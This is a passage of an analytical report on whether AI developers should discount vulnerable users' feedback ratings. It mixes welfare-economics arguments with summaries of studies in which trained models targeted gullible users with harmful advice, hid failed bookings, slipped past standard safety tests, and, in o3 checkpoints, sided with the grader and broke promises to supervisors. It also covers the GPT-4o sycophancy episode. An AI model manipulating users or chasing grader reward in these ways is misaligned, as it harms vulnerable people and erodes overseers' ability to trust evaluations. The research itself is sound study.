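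Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who use such a standard picture people as perfectly rational agents trapped inside error-prone psychological shells. The planner's job is then to work out what the inner agent wants. They object that nobody has explained how this agent reasons or given any psychological evidence that it exists.

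In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already owned the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. A difference this large looks irrational, but we cannot tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has perfect information, intelligence and willpower but otherwise shares the feelings of an ordinary man named Joe. Joe chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows exactly how each would affect his health and enjoyment, but those facts may not settle how much health a given amount of enjoyment is worth. If they don't, he can take whichever is at the front without making an error in reasoning. So Joe could stop making errors and still choose inconsistently. Similarly, a user who wants comfort at night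 and candour the next day might understand the situation correctly both times but weigh relief against friendship differently.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a moderate form of the view these critics attack. He thinks preferences are usually good evidence about well-being, though satisfying them is not the same as making someone's life go well. He also thinks analysts should reduce the influence of flaws such as inattention, short-sightedness and addiction. But he and Brynn Welch have reservations about nudges, because steering people through their psychological weaknesses leaves them with less control over their own evaluations than persuading them with reasons does.

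Hausman argues that we can identify what matters most to a person without imagining an agent inside them. On his view, if Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he is better off with the fruit than the cake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *‘On the Econ within’* that Joe feels this regret in front of a mirror, when he isn't hungry and is looking at his waistline. In the cafeteria he believes that life has room for small pleasures, and if he had brought too little money for the cake, he would have regretted that instead. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self does not help, since his answer may depend on where he is.

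This is a good reply to a developer who treats next-day regret as decisive. It is weaker when the two Joes disagree about a fact. Infante and colleagues accept that customers make a mistake when they overpay for identical electricity. A user who wrongly believes that the assistant knows something about their friends is more like the electricity customer than like Joe.

### Bernheim's defence

Bernheim agrees with much of the criticism. He calls "true preferences" fictions, and he wants the analyst to accept an inconclusive answer when well-informed choices conflict. He argues that his own method does not require an inner agent, because he discards a choice only when the person made a mistake of fact or logic.

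In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden still objects to how researchers interpreted the compound-interest experiment. They trusted some people's valuations of a final payout over their valuations of a growth rate. He argues that a rate and a final sum are two ways of describing the same investment, and neither is more correct. In his view, the researchers took people's ignorance of economists' mathematics as evidence of a mistake in their everyday decisions, and he calls this "rationalistic elitism".

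Bernheim suggests checking what information people would pay for. If people shown a growth rate would pay to learn the final sum, but people shown the final sum would pay nothing to learn the rate, then the sum is what they need in order to choose. That seems a fair answer about investments, because it relies on what people themselves want to know. Sugden's warning still matters for children, because a 13-year-old who cannot explain what sycophancy means may still know when an assistant is flattering them. A developer should therefore test whether young users understand the replies they rated, not whether they understand how language models work.

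The philosopher Johanna Thoma offers a different defence, judging a choice by what the person would conclude if they reasoned well from their current interests. Sugden doubts that this gives a fixed starting point, since people's sense of what matters in life may shift with the setting as much as their taste in snacks. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to avoid both the inner agent and the implausible psychology it requires by treating rationality as a matter of how a person's attitudes fit together. But the analyst may still have to decide which of two conflicting attitudes should give way. Whitman and Rizzo (2015), in *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism*, argue that even if inconsistency were irrational, it would not entitle a paternalist to pick one preference and call it the true one.

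Sunstein gives what he calls a "brisk" answer to such worries. As Sugden paraphrases it, some errors are so obvious and so harmful that we can act on them without defining error. That is plausible when a user approves of advice to stop taking essential medicine. But it doesn't help a developer decide how to treat the message about the friends, because reasonable people disagree about how much comfort to offer someone having a bad night.

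### Sugden's alternative

Sugden's own proposal, first set out in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), is that having more options is in each person's interest, whether or not their choices are consistent. He compares himself to a financial adviser who recommends a larger pension without asking whether the client will spend it on cruises or on a home for stray dogs. His proposal rests on an ideal he calls the responsible agent, someone who treats their future choices as their own even if they can't predict them and might not like them now.

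Sugden allows some exceptions in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*. He accepts that some people want outside help to resist addictive products, though he thinks such cases are uncommon. He also accepts that public bodies may correct errors that people acknowledge. For example, most consumers would admit that they don't read the small print in an insurance contract, so they can welcome a regulator that makes insurers display the important clauses. He rejects the same argument for fuel-economy rules unless car buyers themselves believe they give too little attention to fuel costs.

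Consumer sovereignty supports giving users control over the assistant, which is different from counting every rating in full. In Sugden's account, a sovereign "expresses her will, and her subjects obey". She does not report a preference to an observer who then decides how much weight to give it. A user who presses thumbs up is reporting a preference in this way, even if the observer gives it full weight. A developer could come closer to sovereignty by letting users choose between a gentler and a more candid assistant and switch whenever they like. It could also tell users that people tend to overrate flattery when upset, ask whether they recognise this in themselves, and discount the crisis ratings of those who say they do.

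Sugden's responsible agent is a poor description of a young child, and his criterion largely leaves out how one person's options affect everyone else. He concedes that a new hypermarket might change its customers' tastes, and that these tastes might spread through a small town in a way that bypasses other residents' choices, a possibility his book did not consider. Ratings that train a single model have a similar effect, since each one changes what other people will be offered. Someone who values opportunity can defend a user's right to choose a flattering assistant without defending that user's influence over what other people are offered.

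Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, in *Taking psychology seriously*, consider Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but think it still draws too little on psychology. They stress that people value a sense of competence and autonomy, and Sugden agrees that this sense grows when people get feedback on the consequences of their actions. A teenager who rates replies for a year without learning what effect the ratings had gets no such feedback.

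### What a developer cannot know

Even a developer with the right theory of welfare would need to know a great deal about its users. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman (2009) compare paternalists to the central planners whom Friedrich Hayek criticised for lacking knowledge that was scattered among millions of people. In a shorter version on the blog Agoraphilia, *Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2010), they concede that planners could help people by those people's own standards if they knew their true preferences, their biases, and the settings in which those biases appear. Without that knowledge, planners may well make people's decisions worse. Much of this knowledge is local and tacit, as Rizzo and Whitman (2019) argue in *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking*, so users could not simply report it in a survey.

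A planner may miss that people often correct for their own weaknesses. A teenager who knows that the assistant flatters everyone may enjoy the flattery and react with a heart, but ignore the advice. A developer who discounts the heart on the assumption that the teenager was fooled is correcting for a mistake the teenager didn't make.

Such errors add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of 10,000 ratings come from people in acute distress. A detector that catches 90% of those ratings and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 450 correctly and 475 wrongly.

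| Group | Ratings | Flagged and excluded |
|---|---|---|
| In distress, misunderstood the reply | 333 | 300 |
| In distress, understood the reply | 167 | 150 |
| Not in distress | 9,500 | 475 |

The developer excludes 925 ratings to remove 300 that rest on a misunderstanding linked to distress, so about two thirds of the excluded ratings had no such fault. Losing the 475 ratings that were false alarms would hardly matter if they were spread evenly across users. The loss could do more damage if the detector tended to flag people who write emotionally or in a second language, because the model would then learn less about what those people find useful.

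In a passage from their 2020 book, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020), Rizzo and Whitman predict that policymakers who lack knowledge will rely on "simple rules of thumb and unjustified assumptions". They add that policymakers presumably share the biases they set out to correct. A company might, for example, exclude everyone under 18, or every conversation that mentions self-harm. Both rules are easy to apply, but the second would throw out the rating of a user who was asking about a friend.

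Defenders of paternalism reply that planners don't need perfect knowledge, only better judgement than the people they overrule. According to *Expert Paternalism*, an article in the *Florida Law Review*, experts decide better than laypeople even when they have similar biases. Sunstein has suggested that behavioural research can overcome the knowledge problem, but Rizzo and Whitman dispute this in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*. The appeal to expertise is stronger for some parts of a model's reply than for others. A psychiatrist knows more than most users about what repeated reassurance does to an anxious person, but the user knows more about how their own friends have behaved in the past.

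Hayek's knowledge problem counts against confidently discounting some ratings, but it also counts against training a single model for everyone, even if it counts all ratings equally. His solution was to let people act on what they know, whereas a developer who pools ratings into one reward model turns an average into a single policy for everyone. That policy is still a central plan, even if including every rating makes it better informed in some ways.

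### Wanting less because one has less

Some philosophers are more troubled by preferences that people form by adjusting to a bad situation than by those that come from errors or passing moods. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster illustrated such preferences with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes are sour, and stops wanting them, only because he can't reach them. Elster distinguished this process, which happens without a person's awareness, from deliberately learning to be content with what is possible.

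In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described Indian women who put up with unequal pay or violence at home partly because they had come to see it as a woman's lot. She concluded that satisfaction is a poor measure of justice, and proposed a list of capabilities that every society should secure for its members, including bodily health and safety from assault.

Some ratings probably reflect users' adaptation to limited alternatives. A lonely 15-year-old may love an assistant that agrees with everything because nobody else listens. The assistant may have contributed to this if months of its flattery have taught the user to expect nothing better. Such users may be common in the companionable chats where Meta's test gained the most hearts, although the data do not show this. Counting their ratings in full could lead a company to build more of what people settle for.

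But a developer who dismisses the rating for this reason is telling a deprived person that deprivation has spoiled their judgement. The philosopher Serene Khader objects to this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She argues that people in bad circumstances often make reasonable trade-offs among poor options, and that we should not assume they lack autonomy. For her, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was shaped by bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. She wants outsiders to identify such preferences by deliberating with the people who hold them.

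A 15-year-old may prefer a reply about getting through the evening to one that advises talking to their parents because the parents would punish them for asking for help. An adult who has never met the family could easily mistake this sensible preference for avoidance or impaired judgment. The developer would learn more by offering a third reply, perhaps one that suggests a teacher or a confidential helpline, and seeing whether the preference changes.

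### Does discounting a rating wrong the rater?

Dworkin defined paternalism in 1972 as interference with a person's liberty of action for reasons that concern only that person's good. Discounting a user's rating does not fit this definition, because the user can still say anything, read the same reply and submit the same rating. The developer also acts largely for the sake of other users, and Mill allowed even compulsion to prevent harm to others.

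Discounting distressed users' preferences is also paternalistic toward future users. The developer expects future users in distress to approve of the validating reply, but trains the model to give them a more candid one for their own good. Dworkin used the term "impure paternalism" for restricting one group in order to protect another from its own choices, as a ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. Discounting resembles this, except that the people whose preferences are discounted lose influence over training instead of being restricted. It is also milder, since a user who dislikes the candid reply can ask for a gentler one.

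Other philosophers define paternalism more broadly. Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that a person can be paternalistic without limiting anyone's liberty, by substituting their judgement for another's on matters that are properly the other's to control, because they think their own is better. A panel that decides what comforts a particular user comes close to this. But no single user has a claim to control how a model answers everyone else, so even on Shiffrin's definition the rater's complaint is only partly justified.

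The remaining objection is that discounting people's preferences insults them. Whether it does depends on the developer's reason. Dropping ratings from users who misread a reply need not demean anyone, provided that the developer treats calm adults the same way. But a developer that ignores everything under-18s think, including their views on explanations of fractions, treats their judgement as worthless. Concealment makes the insult worse. A company that shows a distressed user a feedback button, thanks them for pressing it and discards the answer has only pretended to ask. The objection therefore holds against blanket or hidden exclusions, but not against narrow rules that the company explains.

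A critic might instead appeal to equal standing, since democracies do not give depressed citizens half a vote, however poor their judgement is at the time. Ratings, however, already give people unequal influence, because some people rate more often than others and people who never use the product have no influence at all. Democracies also exclude children from voting, although children have a legal right to be heard. The objection therefore supports a claim to some real route of influence rather than to equally weighted ratings. A developer could meet that claim by discounting crisis ratings and giving people who have been through a crisis a part in writing the standard that replaces them, but not by handing the whole matter to clinicians.

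The objection that developers will make errors withstands criticism best, because it doesn't depend on a theory of respect. Developers will misjudge who is distressed, whether distress misled them, and what they would otherwise have chosen. But counting every rating also produces errors, so the objection supports limited discounting rather than none. Developers would discount only the kinds of rating that evidence has shown to be misleading, then check whether the model's replies improved.

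Finally, a developer's own interests can bias its choice of which ratings to count. Flattery may keep people using the product, which gives the company a motive to count distressed users' approval. Fear of lawsuits could lead it to ignore their complaints. For example, if people in crisis give a thumbs down to a scripted reply that lists a helpline and ends the conversation, the company could attribute the rating to distress and keep the script. Because self-interest can bias the decision in either direction, it doesn't settle whether these ratings should count. But it does give users good reason to insist that the company set its rule before seeing whether the ratings are favorable, apply the same rule to thumbs up and thumbs down, and let someone outside the company check the results.

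## Training experiments in which a few users give misleading approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small language model trained on simulated ratings learned to give harmful advice to the few users who rewarded it and sound advice to nearly everyone else. This suggests that developers can't rely on the many users who disapprove of bad advice to outvote the few who approve of it, and may still need rules for discounting some users' approval.

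### Simulated users and repeated training

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. They used another model to write about 128,000 opening situations, enough that none was repeated during training. In each round, Llama replied to a new batch of openings while a language model, usually another copy of Llama, played the user and rated every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and ignored the rest. They used this method because real people leave most replies unrated, and simulated users were bad at imitating that.

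The researchers then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single ratings, and began the next round with the updated model. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, separately in each of four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | To encourage the habit |
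| Booking-assistance | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Action-advice | A pleasant experience after trying something risky | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user would try it |
| Political-questions | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree, however extreme the view |

At first, every simulated user gave ratings of this kind. The original model had behaved well except for some lapses in action-advice, but within a few rounds the trained model began giving harmful replies, which grew more extreme. In one therapy-talk case, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from the pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model praised the plan and explained how to hide it. Three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest more than three times the size of Llama, changed in the same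 way.

### Two users in a hundred

Users are unlikely to all reward such advice, especially in therapy-talk, because many people who seek help value hard truths. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy-talk setting with two kinds of user. They called users "gameable" if a model could win their approval by harmful means. The other users gave higher ratings to good advice. The model also saw notes about each user, like those an assistant with a memory might keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

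When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising the other 98% properly. Reducing the share of gameable users to that level did little to reduce the harm to those who remained.

The researchers tested a model trained with 10% gameable users on two versions of the same man, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared that exhaustion would cost him his job. The model told him to take a small amount of the drug when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance. It urged him to stay clean when they described him as willing to examine what addiction had done to his family.

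In this test the researchers also asked the model to write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer. Still, anyone who searched it for hostile intentions would mostly have found statements of concern for the user.

Because the model could read in the notes which users were gullible, the researchers tested whether it could learn to target them from other cues. In one version, gameable users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue. The model learned to target them even faster than before, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first. When the researchers removed the notes, the model learned to tell the groups apart from the users' own messages. When both groups had identical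 openings, the model could distinguish them only from the rest of the conversation. It then made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. These variations show that the cue can be arbitrary, but they all used equal numbers of the two groups, so they do not repeat the 2% test.

### Why the majority does not outvote them

A model writes a new reply in each conversation and can make it depend on anything in the text, whereas an election has one result for everybody. The majority's ratings therefore have little influence on the replies to people who sound different from the majority.

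Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant and 20 of them are vulnerable. Those 20 rate a validating reply 9 and a candid reply 4, while the other 980 rate the validating one 3 and the candid one 7.

| What the model does | Rating from the 980 | Rating from the 20 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is candid with everyone | 7 | 4 | 6.94 |
| Validates everyone | 3 | 9 | 3.12 |
| Validates only the 20 | 7 | 9 | 7.04 |

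The model earns the highest average rating by validating the 20 and being candid with everyone else. The gain over universal candour is only 0.1 on average, but in a conversation with one of the 20, validation scores five points higher than candour, and the other 980 users' ratings don't affect that comparison. When vulnerable users are rarer, the model meets them less often and may take longer to learn, but validation still earns a higher rating from them. A popular product would also supply plenty of examples, since 2% of a million rated conversations is 20,000.

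The majority's good judgement protects vulnerable users only when the model cannot tell the two groups apart, so a model that is better at identifying vulnerable users gives them less of this protection. With these numbers, validation gains five points if the user is vulnerable and loses four if not, so it scores higher on average than candour when the chance that the user is vulnerable exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. If a cue appears in messages from 18 of the 20 vulnerable users and 49 of the others, only 27% of the users who show it are vulnerable, so candour scores higher. If only 10 of the others show the cue, the figure rises to 64%, and validation scores higher.

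Halving the weight of the 20 users' ratings would cut validation's advantage from five points to 2.5, but validation would still be rewarded more unless another training signal opposed it. Excluding the ratings would remove the advantage, but the developer would have to identify them first. In the favourite-colour test, the model exploited a cue that no developer would have thought to look for.

### Two remedies that fell short

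Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples of safe behaviour to every round of training, taken from two public collections of replies that people had compared for helpfulness or safety. The harm in therapy-talk fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, probably because examples of good behaviour in ordinary conversations do little to change what earns approval from a user who shows the cue.

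The other remedy was to filter the ratings by having GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried filtering with a plain instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere, and filtering failed in two ways.

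In therapy-talk and political-questions, the model learned to produce bad replies even though the judge caught most of them. It had trained only on borderline conversations that the judge accepted. The slightly more indulgent replies in those conversations presumably still earned better ratings, and the model became more indulgent than any example it had seen. This fits the earlier finding that models can learn sycophancy from comparisons that contain no blatant flattery.

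In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge missed subtler misbehaviour. The researchers had explicitly told it that users could not see the booking system's errors and that hiding one was deceptive. With the filter in place, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead began to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. Users would soon have caught the lie, but they might never notice this steering, because a user who gives up on a trip never discovers that the booking failed.

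### Tests that missed the change

The researchers also checked whether a developer would have noticed the problem from standard safety tests. Two tests measured sycophancy, meaning how much a model changes its answers or its feedback on a piece of work after the user expresses an opinion. A third counted how often the model completed sentences with toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy-talk model trained with 2% gameable users matched the original model's scores.

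Adding safety examples to the training made the problem harder to detect. The models scored better on the tests but still encouraged harmful habits in therapy-talk conversations, so a developer relying on the scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked. The tests missed the problem because nothing in their questions suggested a gameable user. Finding it would require testing the model on conversations like those in which it had learned the behaviour, which usually only the developer has.

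### How far the result carries

The experiment does not show how many real people would reward such advice, because the researchers decided in advance what each simulated user would like. They considered a trial with real users too costly and ethically doubtful. Parts of the set-up were also artificial. The booking system always failed, and users in action-advice enjoyed the risky things they tried. The favourite-colour cue separated the two groups perfectly, whereas real signs of vulnerability are much less reliable. The researchers tested a mixed population only in therapy-talk. Their model learned almost entirely from simulated users' ratings, while companies usually combine user feedback with other signals. The model, Llama-3-8B, was small even for 2024.

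The experiment shows that a low share of misleading ratings does not guarantee safety. The argument about separate replies applies whenever some users reward bad advice and the model can recognise those users well enough, regardless of the model's size or the exact training method.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested the effect of model size in the closest follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models, the largest about 28 times the size of the smallest. Half of their simulated users were gameable, so they did not retest the 2% figure. They measured how much worse each model treated gameable users than the rest.

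Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy-talk, where the correlation between model size and harm was −0.84, but more in action-advice and political-questions, where the correlations were 0.81 and 0.72. The researchers attributed the difference to the information the models were given. The therapy-talk instructions cast the model as a therapist and stated that the user was easily swayed, and larger models responded to these explicit warnings with more caution. In action-advice, the only cue was the user's style of writing, and larger models were better at detecting a wish for validation and satisfying it. One such user, a 23-year-old who wanted to become a model, asked about taking up smoking to stay thin, and a trained AI model replied, "I think you'd be a fool not to try".

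When the researchers gave action-advice a therapist's role and explicit notes, and removed the differences in writing style, its results came close to those of therapy-talk. This matters for real assistants because distressed people are more likely to reveal their distress through their writing than to arrive with a label. Current models can use what people reveal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 12 of 15 models used a customer's distress or money troubles to push an option that a business had secretly told them to promote, though this resulted from instructions, not from training on ratings.

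Eshuijs and colleagues also examined the source of the protection in therapy-talk. Two mid-sized models that had never had safety training became about as harmful as the smallest safety-trained ones, so size alone did not explain the protection. The training method may matter too. The 2024 experiment selected the best-rated conversations from a large batch, so a single unusual reply could influence the model if it pleased someone. Eshuijs and colleagues had each model compare five of its own replies to the same message, which gives behaviour that the model rarely produces less chance to influence training. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a real product are more like the earlier method, because people tend to give them only when a reply stands out.

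Most of the seven safety tests failed to predict which models would become harmful, and so did the models' behaviour before training. Three models of different sizes from one family all treated both groups of users alike before training, but afterwards one of them exploited gameable users more than the smallest models in the family did.

In both advice settings, replies that asked the user a question tended to get higher ratings, whether or not the replies were harmful. A developer may be able to make good advice more appealing by adding questions, without giving less weight to anyone's ratings. But the ratings were simulated and agreed poorly with a second language model's ratings, so this needs testing with real people.

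### Pleasing the grader instead of the user

If a more careful judge rated answers in place of vulnerable users, the model would no longer be rewarded for exploiting those users, but it would still be learning to satisfy whoever scores its answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* whether models come to care more about the grader, the automated process that scores them in training, than about users or developers.

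When the grader rewards what users want, a model's behaviour cannot show which of them it is trying to satisfy. The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned, for example, that the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another, while the second copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote in the style it associated with the grader, the model was following the grader rather than the user.

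The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against both users and developers. In an honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes the same pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

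These experiments mostly used coding tasks, and none involved distressed users, so they don't show that a model would exploit a panel of clinicians as it exploited gullible users. But they do suggest that a model may give frightened teenagers good replies because it has learned what the panel rewards, then behave differently when it has reason to think that nobody from the panel is checking.

### When the reward model cannot see who is rating

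In the therapy-talk experiment, the users harmed were the ones whose ratings had caused the harm. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a few users' ratings can also change a model's answers to everyone. When a developer pools comparisons without recording who made them, the majority's preferences can determine what answers a minority receives.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's rating but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the rater's income, age or mood. They imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The assistant therefore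 learns to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most students but seriously harms those who can't afford college without help.

The researchers proved that pooled comparisons work like an old voting rule called the Borda count. For a reward model, the Borda count of an answer is the average probability that a rater prefers it to one of the alternatives:

BC(a) = average of P(a over b) across all alternatives b

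If raters compare every pair of answers equally often and the data are plentiful, a standard reward model ranks the answers in exactly this order. The reason lies in how training fits the scores. At the best fit, the wins that the scores predict for each answer, added up over all its rivals, must equal the wins that the answer actually received:

sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(a over b)

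The left side increases with an answer's score, so an answer with more total wins must get a higher score, no matter who supplied those wins.

Suppose a pupil writes that they can't face school tomorrow, and the assistant could offer study tips, make a joke or ask whether something has happened. Pupils who are just behind with their homework prefer the tips, then the joke, then the question, while pupils who are being bullied prefer the question, then the tips, then the joke. Both groups send the same message, so the reward model gives each reply the same score for both.

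| Share of bullied pupils among raters | Study tips | Joke | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

The question ranks last when bullied pupils make up 10% of the raters and first when they make up 70%, even though no individual has changed their mind. It ranks first only when they make up more than two thirds of the raters, so a simple majority isn't always enough. At 60%, most raters prefer the question to both of the other replies, but the study tips still rank first because everyone prefers them to the joke.

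Comparisons also leave out how much each reply matters. Suppose the tips, joke and question are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a pupil who is behind with homework, and 1, 0 and 30 to one who is being bullied. If 10% of pupils are bullied, the average benefit is 2.8 for the tips, 1.8 for the joke and 3.9 for the question. The question does the most good but still ranks last, because votes record which reply a pupil prefers, not how badly they need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover average benefit from such comparisons alone, however many there are. They also warn that favouring the people with the strongest preferences could be dangerous. For example, if some users wanted flattery strongly enough, flattering everyone would have the highest average score.

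The Borda count can also reward dishonest voting. If the bullied pupils made up 60% of the raters and pretended to prefer the joke to the tips, the tips would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 and the question would win. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider such tactics less of a concern for language models, because there are so many possible answers and training has to score all of them instead of choosing one winner.

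They point out other ways in which rating AI answers differs from voting. In a textbook election, a fixed set of voters ranks every candidate. Raters of AI answers may not represent the population, and each sees only a small sample of the answers. The effective electorate can therefore change from one topic to the next. For example, people in distress may supply 2% of all ratings but most of the ratings on messages about despair, so they could have little influence on how the model explains algebra but largely determine how it responds to a crisis.

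There is also evidence of hidden context in real training data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two replies and others the less harmful. They trained three reward models and tested them on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving dangerous help. The model trained only on helpfulness judgements scored the dangerous reply above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harm judgements and 25.1% for the model trained on both. This third model was trained without a record of which standard each rater had used, so its scores blended the two. The researchers suggest training reward models to report a range of scores so that developers can see such disagreements.

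Hidden context complicates the case for excluding vulnerable users' ratings. In therapy-talk, gameable users rewarded advice that hurt them, and excluding their ratings would have removed the incentive to give it. But the bullied pupils know something the other raters don't. If they mention the bullying, the model can use that cue to give them the reply they need, using the same ability that let it exploit gullible users. If they don't mention it, only their ratings support the question. A developer who dropped those ratings because the pupils were upset would move the question from first place to last, even if 70% of the raters had wanted it.

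## Records from deployed assistants

The training experiments relied on simulated users. Companies hold records of what real users like, and a few have published some of them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had concluded that there was a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

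The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A signal can lose influence in this way without changing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid reply one point above a validating one, while the thumbs signal scores the validating reply 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal carries 70% of the weight and the thumbs signal 30%, the candid reply leads by 0.25. If the changes to memory and data each add 0.15 to the validating reply's combined score, either one alone leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.10, so each looks harmless when the company tests it separately. Together they put the validating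 reply ahead by 0.05. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who tried it liked it. But OpenAI measures such reactions partly by thumbs ratings, which it had also used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval without being more helpful would therefore do well in both training and the test.

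Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. The company's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the approval of users in the A/B test than to the impressions of a few testers, and later called this "the wrong call".

The testers' judgement was better than the users' in this case, which gives some support to using proxies. However, OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery that reward caused. It also gave no separate results for minors or people in distress. The users who liked the new version were a general sample, and their approval was still misleading, so discounting only vulnerable users' ratings might not have prevented the problem.

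User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI monitored the weekend it discovered the problem. The flattery was easy to notice because the model flattered everyone. If it had flattered only a small group, as the model in the therapy-talk simulation did, far fewer people would have had reason to complain.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add an early trial phase for users who volunteer. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the update, the company said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not promise in either statement to stop training on thumbs ratings. Measuring satisfaction for longer should help with advice that people later regret, but it does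 little about a false belief that keeps someone satisfied for months.

### What Claude users' conversations contained

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for both problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The two lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models read the conversations. A small model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as debugging, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one step of a human's, a fairly loose standard, since one step separates mild from moderate.

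The researchers wanted to know how often an assistant leads people away from reality or from their own values. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for three kinds of distortion:

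- Reality distortion, where the assistant confirms a doubtful belief. In severe cases, Claude agreed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against the user.
- Value judgement distortion, where the user hands moral judgement to the assistant. Claude declared people's partners toxic or narcissistic and told users to leave them.
- Action distortion, where the assistant takes over personal decisions. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic interest and sent the messages unchanged.

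Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

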